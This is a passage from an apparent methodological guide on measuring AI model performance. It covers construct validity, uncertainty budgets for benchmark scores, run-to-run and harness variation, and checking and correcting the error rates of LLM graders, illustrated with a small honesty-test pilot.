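Comparing benchmarks in pairs can miss a common cause behind all of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used latent factor models, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, to look for such causes. The basic model is

x = Lf + e

where x is the list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, called factors, and e is error specific to each test. The numbers in L, called loadings, describe how strongly each score depends on each factor. If two tests both measure mathematics, they should have large loadings on the same factor, which is convergent evidence. A history test should have a small loading on it, which is discriminant evidence.

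Kearns applied this to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The models' size, measured by their number of parameters, accounted for about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.47). Kearns concluded that the factor was largely a stand-in for size and not an ability in its own right.

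He then built a version in which size influences the hidden abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve. This produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. One covered simple counting and parsing tasks, another tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third tasks that require keeping track of several steps.

The result is less conclusive than it looks. A version with the S-shaped curve but no size term split the variation almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, not the size term, probably broke up the dominant factor, and all three factors still tracked size. Kearns's version also predicted held-out tasks with a lower average error than an earlier method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one set of tasks. Factor models are a promising way to test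 validity, but they haven't yet established which abilities language models have.

#### Predictive evidence

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared a factor analysis with a test of prediction and got different answers from the two. He used a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations (the same model at two effort settings counts as two configurations). Four "economic" benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work and multi-step tasks. His main analyses used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

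Zhu's factor analysis found only one factor by a rule he had set in advance, so the economic benchmarks did not stand out as a separate ability. He then hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and a three-factor version accounted for 81%, so the benchmarks did contain some information that a single average missed. The improvement reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods, although those methods fitted the data less well.

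This is only partial predictive evidence, because Zhu predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores. To show that the economic benchmarks predict performance at professional work, someone would have to compare their scores with independent assessments of that work. Zhu also found that the main factor correlated with the models' release dates (R² = 0.51). A leaderboard that compares models released months apart may therefore mostly sort them by release date, whatever its scores are meant to measure.

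### What four models can show

The honesty pilot is far too small for most of these methods. Even if her test and another honesty test ranked all four models in the same order, the match could be chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly about once in 24 tries.

Weak agreement would be hard to interpret too. Random error in either test pulls the correlation towards zero, roughly according to

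observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, two perfect measures of the same construct would show a correlation of only about 0.5. The same applies to Parts 1 and 2, which have just 15 items each.

Other checks work with very few models. The evaluator can give the 30 items, without their part labels, to people who did not write them and ask what each one tests. If they can't tell Part 1 items from Part 2 items, the two parts may not test different things. She can also read the failed responses, as Bean and colleagues recommend, to see why B failed six of the 15 items in Part 1. If B failed most of the six because it misread the documents, Part 1 is partly a reading test.

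She can also check the score by changing a model's instructions. Telling the model to mislead users should lower its score sharply, and telling it to be very cautious should not raise it. Either check needs only one model, and a surprising result would reveal a problem with the test before she pays for a larger one.

She needs more models for convergent and discriminant evidence, but she doesn't have to run every test herself, because Desai and colleagues released their scores for all 53 models. She could run her honesty items on a subset of those models and see whether the results correlate with existing measures of reasoning, refusal or bias.

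### If validity is never finally proved

One could object that this standard is impossible to meet. The educational testing theorist Samuel Messick described validity as a matter of degree and validation as a process that continues for as long as people use a test. If evaluators must wait for proof, they can never compare models, and people who have to choose between models will rely on marketing or anecdotes instead.

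The objection is right that proof is the wrong standard, but the amount of evidence an evaluator needs depends on what she claims. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They ask for more clarity when people treat the same score as a measure of logical reasoning. Chidichimo and colleagues likewise match their tests to the intended use and set no universal pass mark. The honesty evaluator needs much less evidence to say what each model did on direct questions and on unrequested disclosures than to say which model is more honest.

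Some comparisons also hold even when people disagree about the definition. If A had passed more items than B in both parts, it would have led under any weighting, and the evaluator would not have needed to resolve that dispute. She would still have needed evidence that the items measure honesty and that the lead was larger than chance would readily produce.

When the parts rank the models differently, someone with a specific use in mind can choose the weights. A service that gives medical information might reasonably count Part 2 double, because a missing warning could harm a patient. B would then lead by 35 points to 34. But each item in Part 2 would be worth two points, so A would lead again if B had failed one more of them.

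## Listing what makes a score vary

B could have failed that one extra item for reasons unrelated to honesty. The evaluator might have written a slightly harder question, or B might have answered differently on a second attempt. To know how far such reasons could move any of the four totals, she needs to list them and estimate how much each one matters.

Measurement scientists call such a list an uncertainty budget. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as a statement of a measurement uncertainty, its components, and how they are calculated and combined. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), whose main text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), gives the standard method for drawing one up. The committee wrote it mainly for physical quantities such as mass and voltage, but the steps are general enough to use for test scores.

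### Drawing up the budget

The evaluator starts by stating exactly what she is estimating and correcting any errors she knows about. She then lists the remaining sources of variation and gives each a standard uncertainty, which is its size expressed as a standard deviation. Finally, she combines the uncertainties.

An evaluator can either measure a standard uncertainty or judge it. Measuring it (a "Type A" evaluation in the GUM) means statistically analysing repeated observations, such as repeated runs of the same item. Judging it ("Type B") means using other information, such as earlier tests or general experience. The labels record only how the evaluator got the number, and they do not correspond to random and systematic error.

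Suppose an evaluator believes that rewording the test's instructions would move a score by at most 5 points in either direction, and she has no reason to think any shift within that range is more likely than another. The standard uncertainty is then 5/√3, or about 2.9 points.

A judged figure can belong beside measured ones in the budget, since measured figures can be unreliable too. JCGM calculates that a standard deviation estimated from ten normally distributed observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from 50 observations by about 10%. Leaving a source out of the budget is also a judgement, because it treats the source's effect as zero.

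If the sources are independent and their effects simply add up, the combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃² + …)

Because the components are squared before they are added, the largest ones account for most of the total uncertainty. Components of 10 points and 3 points combine to 10.4 points, so reducing the smaller one would hardly improve the result.

A budget does not protect against mistakes. JCGM excludes blunders in recording or analysing data, and evaluators cannot list an effect they have not noticed. Before the three teams in the 2024 pilot traced the fault in Singapore's answer extraction, even a careful budget for Singapore's score would have left it out.

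### Choice of items and repeated runs

Model C passed 21 of the 30 items, or 70%. Suppose many repeated runs show that it always passes 17 of the items, passes each of another eight half the time, and always fails the other five. Its score will average 70%, but a single run could easily produce 20 or 22 passes.

The between-item variance describes how much C's pass rate differs from one item to another, and here it is about 0.14. The within-item variance describes how much C's results differ between runs of the same item. An item with pass rate p contributes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for each of the eight uncertain items and zero for the others, so the average is about 0.07. Miller shows how the two combine:

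variance of the mean = (between-item variance + within-item variance / runs) / items

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With one run per item, it is √((0.14 + 0.07) / 30), or 8.4 percentage points.

| Runs per item | Standard error for 30 items |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 7.0 points |
| Unlimited | 6.8 points |

Repeated runs reduce only the within-item part. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator would have only 30 items, and a different 30 might have been easier or harder for C. She could get the same 6.8 points by writing 15 more items and running all 45 once.

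Reruns help more when a model's results on the same item vary more from run to run. Miller works through a case in which pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running each item four times then halves the variance of the mean, and unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds, compared with one-third for model C. For a model that scores 70%, the variance in pass rates between items and the average variance between runs of the same item must add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but a single run of each item does not reveal how much comes from each.

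If she runs each item ten times, she should average each item's ten results before calculating the standard error. Treating the 300 results as 300 independent items would give 2.6 points instead of 7.0.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured how much results vary between runs. They ran agents built on 15 models five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 26 from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. For each task they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Model C would average 0.73 on the honesty test, because 22 of its 30 items score 1 and the other eight score 0.

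Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in every model they tested, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The evaluator should therefore measure within-item variance separately for each of the four models.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents an earlier stage of the same study, with 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. It explains that the split between the two variances matters for debugging as well as for the standard error. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks in every run and the other on different tasks each time. A developer can investigate a fixed set of failures much more easily than unpredictable ones.

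#### Why a temperature of zero doesn't help

Evaluators sometimes try to remove run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero for every model that allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation in those models to causes such as rounding in parallel computation and changing load on the providers' servers.

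Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, even when it makes every run identical. In one of his examples, a model's pass rates on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the answer it previously gave more often, so every pass rate becomes either 0 or 1. The within-item variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per item, the standard error is unchanged, and reruns can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In another of Miller's examples, this change alone raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

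### Benchmark and generalised accuracy

The choice of items belongs in the uncertainty budget if the evaluator wants to estimate accuracy across all similar items (generalised accuracy), but not if they want to estimate accuracy on these items alone (benchmark accuracy). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) shows that the two need different calculations of uncertainty.

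If the evaluator wants C's benchmark accuracy, the 30 items are fixed and only the runs vary. The standard error is then √(0.07/30), or 4.8 points, with one run per item and 1.5 points with ten. For generalised accuracy, the standard errors are 8.4 and 7.0 points.

Evaluators often calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. NIST explains that this method is valid for generalised accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide.

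The distinction can change the conclusion of a comparison. Suppose two models have roughly the same variances as C, and their average scores over ten runs of the 30 items differ by 7 points. Chance variation between runs gives the difference in benchmark accuracy a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the higher-scoring model is very probably better on these 30 items. But if the models agree only moderately on which items are hard, with a correlation of 0.5 between their pass rates, the standard error of the difference in generalised accuracy is about 7.2 points. That is as large as the gap, so the scores are little evidence of which model would do better on similar items.

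This happens because the difference between two models varies from item to item, as when A led B in Part 1 but trailed it in Part 2. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends breaking down the variance to check whether an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between the agents and the tasks they happened to get.

#### Does a fixed test have sampling error?

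Some evaluators would leave the choice of items off the list. They might argue that there is no sampling error to report, because every model took the same 30 items and nobody drew those items from a larger pool.

This argument is sound for benchmark accuracy, and the between-item variance does drop out of that calculation. But the 4.8 points of run-to-run variation remain, so the score from a single run of a fixed test still needs an interval. The argument also holds only for claims about these 30 items. Once the evaluator describes C's honesty more generally, she is treating the items as examples of something wider.

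The argument does expose a weakness in the calculation for generalised accuracy, which assumes that the items were drawn at random. The evaluator wrote her own items, and she may have favoured subjects she knows or situations that are easy to describe. The 8.4 points show how much the score might change with another set of items written in the same way, but they don't cover the chance that her items as a group are unlike the situations in which people use the model. JCGM lists unrepresentative samples among the common sources of uncertainty.

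### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues also tried estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. A simple version resembles the formula that Desai and colleagues used, with an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, but it treats the difficulties as draws from a wider population and estimates that population's spread.

NIST compared the mixed model with simple averages using simulated data and results from 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The estimated scores were similar, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. This precision depends on additional assumptions about the data, and NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check them.

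The mixed model also showed how tests with similar average scores differ. The 22 models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether a logical argument is valid. Results on the table problems varied less from run to run than results on the logic problems, but more from question to question. An evaluator with money for reruns would therefore gain more by rerunning the logic problems.

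Chemistry questions on GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models, so a version with more chemistry would probably have produced lower scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The honesty evaluator therefore can't make two sets equally difficult by relying on her own sense of which items are hard.

With only four models and 30 items, she should be cautious about using a mixed model for the scores themselves. The results would depend more on its assumptions than they did with NIST's much larger dataset, and she would have less data to check those assumptions with.

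### Items that share a scenario

All of these standard errors for the honesty test assume that the 30 items are independent, but they aren't, because each group of five shares a scenario. If C misunderstands the documents in one scenario, it may fail several of the five items for the same reason.

Suppose the results of two items from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3. Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For groups of m items with a correlation of ρ, it is

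design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The 30 items therefore provide about as much information as 14 independent items (30/2.2). The standard error for C's generalised accuracy rises from 8.4 to 12.4 points. Reruns help even less than before because they don't reduce the error that comes from shared scenarios. Unlimited runs would only lower the standard error to 11.4 points.

The adjustment matters on well-known tests too. Miller calculated standard errors with and without it, using results from Anthropic's models:

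| Test | Items | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

If the groups within each test are treated as equal in size, the design effects imply correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. So 0.3 is a reasonable guess for the honesty test, but the true value could easily be quite different. The evaluator can't estimate it well from her own data because she has only six scenarios.

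Assuming a correlation of zero would be worse. JCGM (2023) warns against unjustified simplifications, including ignoring dependencies between quantities. However, clustering does not affect benchmark accuracy if the runs are independent, because that estimate treats the items and scenarios as fixed.

### Prompt wording

The usual formulas cover variation between items and between runs. As Princeton University points out, NIST acknowledges in its draft guidance that an analysis may not account for the format of the prompt or the conditions in which the model works, either of which could cause random or systematic variation.

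Rabanser and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions. An agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, for instance. Paraphrasing lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. The choice of wording can therefore favour one model over another, which is a particular problem for rankings.

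Their measure probably overstates the problem somewhat. It is each model's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. The cap hides chance improvements on the paraphrases but not chance losses, so some models would score below 1 even if wording had no effect. This bias cannot easily explain why the models differed substantially from one another, but small shortfalls deserve little weight, especially on the 26 tasks of τ-bench.

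The honesty evaluator could measure the effect herself by writing five versions of the instructions that all her items share. This would take 150 responses from each model. She would have to allow for the 4.8 points by which C's score varies between runs even when the instructions stay the same. With only five versions, her estimate of the spread would also be uncertain by about 35%.

For a pilot, an estimate based on judgment may be good enough. In the network's 2024 exercise, the same Llama model's reading scores spanned 9.4 points across three deliberately different prompts. That spread makes a limit of 5 points in either direction defensible, although the evidence comes from one model on a different kind of test.

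### Harness and settings

Changes to the software around a model, called the harness, can have far larger effects. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an agent must work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently it acts compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with one harness and 99.9% with another.

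The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The full results show that effort does not explain the gap:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
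| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an effect in the same direction with Astra.

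Mixing results from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate the difference between two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the scores in a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had itself published, to two different harnesses. Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

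#### Fixing a condition or counting it as uncertainty

The harness should not have a row in the budget, because ARC Prize treats the results from its two harnesses as measuring different things. The Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Under the rule for judged ranges, the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores on the two harnesses would give a standard uncertainty of 10.7 points around a midpoint of 81%. Nobody obtained 81%, and the figure would not describe performance on either harness.

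The evaluator should include the harness in the definition of what she measures, just as the engineer had to specify where on the metal sheet to measure. JCGM says that the detail a definition needs depends on the accuracy required, so she has to name any setting that could change the score enough to matter at the precision she claims.

Astra can't always give each setting its own row and add up the squares, because that formula assumes the sources are independent. In her results, changing the reasoning effort moved the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter, so the effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness.

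Some technical changes matter less. Rabanser and colleagues reordered data fields, changed date formats and renamed parts of the tools' interfaces, and most models did nearly as well as before. But they used only one harness for each benchmark, so they could not measure the effect of replacing the harness.

### Model version

The model's version is another condition to fix and report. If the developer updates model C halfway through the pilot, the 30 results describe a mixture of two models, and extra runs cannot separate them afterwards. The evaluator should record the most exact version name available and the date of every run. A later version needs its own results, even if the product's name stays the same.

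Some developers may change a model without changing its name. JCGM recommends check standards, which are objects that a laboratory measures repeatedly to detect changes in its measurements. The evaluator can do something similar by running the same five items ten times each at the start and end of the pilot. If those items have the same average within-item variance as the other items, the difference between the starting and ending average scores has a standard error of about 5 points. She would probably notice a change of 15 points but could easily miss one of 5.

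### A budget for model C

With one run of each item, the budget for C's score of 70% looks like this, in percentage points:

| Source | How she obtained the figure | Generalised accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Measured with repeated runs | 6.8 | Items fixed |
| Shared scenarios | Judged, from a correlation of 0.3 | 9.2 | Scenarios fixed |
| Variation between runs | Measured with repeated runs | 4.8 | 4.8 |
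| Wording of instructions | Judged, at most 5 points either way | 2.9 | Wording fixed |
| Harness and settings | Fixed and reported | – | – |
| Model version | Fixed and reported | – | – |
| Grader error | Not yet known | – | – |
| **Combined** | | **12.7** | **4.8** |

The row for wording covers only the instructions that all the items share. Each item's own wording already contributes to the differences between items, so if she added a separate figure for it, she would count the same variation twice.

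A common rough interval extends two standard uncertainties either side of the score. For generalised accuracy that would be about 25 points each way, although a better method is needed with so few items. The four models' scores span only 20 points, so each score is a very imprecise measure of its own model. This does not settle how any two models compare, because some sources of uncertainty affect both alike and partly cancel out.

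The budget also helps her decide how to spend her money on the next version of the test:

| Design | Responses per model | Combined standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 items in six scenarios, one run | 30 | 12.7 points |
| The same 30 items, ten runs | 300 | 11.9 points |
| 60 items in 12 scenarios, one run | 60 | 9.2 points |
| 30 items in 30 scenarios, one run | 30 | 8.9 points |

Giving every item its own scenario would reduce the uncertainty in her scores more than collecting ten times as many responses to the existing items. The items would take her longer to write, since each scenario needs its own documents, but she would only have to write them once, not for every model she tests.

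These totals still leave out grader error, so they are probably too small. To estimate that error, she needs someone else to grade a sample of the responses. She cannot estimate it by running the models again with the same grader, because a grader that misunderstands the rule for a pass may make the same mistake every time.

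## Checking the grader

Suppose another AI model graded the 120 responses in the honesty pilot. The grader can pass a response that should fail or fail one that should pass, and the evaluator needs to know how often it does each. Its sensitivity is the share of truly passing responses that it passes, and its specificity is the share of truly failing responses that it fails. A response truly passes or fails if people who apply the written rule carefully judge that it does, so both figures depend on how well those people agree.

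### Which errors change the order

Random mistakes don't cancel out in pass/fail grading. If a model truly passes 24 of 30 items and the grader gets each response wrong 10% of the time, the grader will wrongly fail 2.4 responses on average but wrongly pass only 0.6. The model's expected score drops from 80% to 74%. The expected score of a model that truly passes six items would rise from 20% to 26%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same.

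The general relationship, for random mistakes and consistent bias alike, is

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all models and add up to more than 1, a model with a higher true rate will have a higher observed rate on average. But grader errors shrink the gap between observed rates, so chance can more easily reverse the order of two similar models.

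If a grader's error rate differs between models, their ranking can reverse even without random variation in the scores. A grader may favour models from its own family, perhaps because they write the way it does, or it may score long, confident answers too highly, which helps models that give them more often. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 each gave their own answers a higher win rate than human judges did, but the data were too limited to establish a bias.

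The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same criteria and graders for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs rather than differences in grading. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the same grader applying the same criteria can still be more lenient towards one model than another.

### Grading a sample by hand

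The guidance also recommends checking model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. To compare models, the evaluator needs a random sample of responses from each one. She should remove the models' names, shuffle the responses and hide the model grader's decisions. Two people should then grade the sample separately before discussing it.

Raw agreement between them can be misleading. If each person passes 24 of 30 responses, they would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

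κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 24 of the 30, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.38. The same 80% agreement would give 0.60 if each person had passed half the responses. This effect of unbalanced labels is a good reason to report raw agreement beside kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, discusses the effect.

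Low agreement often means that the rule is unclear. *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025) describes two annotators who labelled psychological defence mechanisms in supportive conversations. They worked through four rounds of ten dialogues and met after each round to review disagreements and update the instructions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50 in the first round, then 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67.

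*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, also requires annotators to match at least 80% of the reference labels in a trial round of 15 or 30 examples to qualify. This is a fairly weak filter, since someone who would match only 70% in the long run has about a one in six chance of passing a 30-example trial.

People can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the main stage of the study of defence mechanisms, both annotators saw suggestions from the same software, which could have raised their agreement without making them more accurate.

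A check of the model grader that pools results across models can reveal that the grader is poor overall, but it can miss leniency towards a single model. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) compared a model grader with three experts on 50 records of agents doing research tasks. The experts agreed well with one another (κ = 0.85). However, the sample covered eight combinations of model and harness, with about six records each, and the paper reports the agreement between grader and experts for the sample as a whole.

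### ARIA's guardrail counts

NIST's ARIA pilot shows how hard it can be to interpret a change in human grades. Greenberg and colleagues state that people, not model graders, supplied all the judgements behind their results. One question asked annotators whether an application had violated its guardrail, NIST's term for a scenario's rules. NIST gives "non-calibrated" and "calibrated" counts:

| Decision | Non-calibrated | Calibrated |
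|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

"Calibrated" probably refers to a process among the annotators, not a statistical correction. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* lists a step called "Annotator Feedback and Calibration", which comes after annotators apply the labelling scheme and before a second review for quality. The presentation does not connect that step to these counts, so this reading is an inference.

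The two columns do not show what calibration changed, because the size of the drop in violations depends on which annotations are counted. Violations make up 29% of the yes-or-no decisions before calibration and 18% after it. They make up 19% of all 964 non-calibrated annotations, and on that basis the share barely changed.

The columns may also count different things. Some of the 508 dialogues must have more than one of the 964 annotations. The 267 calibrated decisions could be one agreed answer per dialogue, or they could cover a different selection of dialogues. To measure the effect of calibration, a reader would need decisions on the same dialogues from before and after calibration, separately for each application.

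### Correcting the scores

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, she can rearrange the earlier equation to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

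Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.95 for both A and B. Its specificity is 0.95 on B's responses but only 0.65 on A's, because A evades questions in fluent prose that the grader often mistakes for an honest answer. The corrected scores are:

- Model A: (0.800 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.65 − 1) = 75.0%
- Model B: (0.733 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 75.9%

After the correction, A's lead of 6.7 points becomes a deficit of 0.9. If the evaluator had estimated the grader's error rates from B's responses alone and used them for both models, the correction would have raised A's score to 83.3% and widened a lead that came from grading errors.

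The corrected order is no more trustworthy than the original one. Specificity depends only on truly failing responses, and A has just seven or eight of them, so a grading decision about one response can change the order. If the grader correctly fails five out of eight, A's corrected score is 73.9%, below B's, but if it correctly fails six, A's score is 78.6%, above B's.

Lee and colleagues give a formula that carries this uncertainty into the result:

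standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the observed rate on n responses and θ is the corrected rate. The specificity q₀ is estimated from m₀ truly failing responses in a separate hand-graded sample, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ truly passing ones. If the evaluator hand-grades 30 further responses from A, of which eight truly fail, the standard error of A's corrected score is 15.2 points, compared with 7.3 points for the uncorrected score. Neither figure accounts for shared scenarios.

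*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction on a larger scale. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis resampled both the reviewed papers and these error rates 10,000 times, so its intervals reflect uncertainty in both. The paper states its main assumption, that the error rates are constant across all the pairs.

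### When the correction makes the comparison worse

Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's decision depends only on whether the response is truly correct. They justify this by noting that evaluators use the same grader and prompt throughout. The assumption matters most when evaluators compare models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the assumption fails.

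Fiedler had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two model graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. On 717 biology questions, Gemma 4's sensitivity was 0.75 for Gemma 3 and 0.98 for Qwen, and its specificity was 0.44 and 0.55. A third of the questions provided the known answers for the corrections, and the rest served as the test:

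| Method, with Gemma 4 as grader | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected grades | 66.7% | 78.2% | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 41.7% | 63.4% | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 57.0% | 63.4% | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The uncorrected grades put the wrong model ahead, and the interval for its lead excluded the true difference. Correcting both models' grades with one model's error rates nearly doubled the false lead. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that reflected the uncertainty, but it was too wide to be useful, even with known answers to about 240 questions per model. The grader's sensitivity and specificity for Gemma 3 add up to only 1.18. The correction divides by that sum minus 1, or 0.18, which greatly magnifies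 any error.

Gemma 4 scored Gemma 3 too low, so in this case the grader did not favour its own family. Some of Gemma 4's apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because it graded the reasoning while the true label depended on the final answer, and a model can reach the right answer through poor reasoning.

Fiedler also tried PPI++, a method that starts from the known answers and uses the grader's decisions only as far as they improve the estimate. It put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at 13.7 points, when the true lead was 4.8. The interval around that estimate, 4.2 to 22.4, barely included the true lead. With twice as many known answers, the interval narrowed to 8.2 to 18.5 and no longer included the true lead.

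Correcting two models' scores with the same grader error rates can produce a false lead, even when a check of the grader looks reassuring. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and the grader's overall quality did not differ clearly between them. But correcting with shared error rates gave Qwen a false lead of 5.7 points with one grader and 8.9 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims when they are low or differ between models, instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable estimate.

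### Judge-aware ranking

Using a panel of graders might seem to avoid the need for hand-grading. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the quality of models and the reliability of graders from the same set of preferences. Each grader sees two responses and picks the better one. The probability that grader k prefers model i to model j is

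1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where s is a model's quality score and γₖ measures how sharply grader k distinguishes between models. In one panel of eight graders, γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. For two models whose scores differ by 0.5, the sharpest grader would prefer the better model about 85% of the time and the weakest about 51%, so the method gives the weakest grader's choices very little weight.

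In simulations, treating all graders as equally reliable made the 95% intervals less accurate as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. Xu and colleagues then had ten graders compare responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models. The ranking that weighted graders by reliability had a correlation of 0.996 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.970 for the unweighted ranking.

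In a panel of six weaker and two stronger graders, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference from 0.83 to 0.92. But this comparison favours weighting, because the reference was the weighted method's own result on the full data.

Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first in the Chatbot Arena ranking, which Xu and colleagues count as an improvement. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 0.725, each with an interval of about ±0.21, so the data barely distinguish them.

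The method also can't detect the error that reversed A and B. It gives each grader one γ for all models, so it can't represent a grader that is lenient only towards A. If most of the panel shared that leniency, the method would treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. Xu and colleagues leave shared biases to future work and recommend panels drawn from several model families.

### Grading the whole pilot by hand

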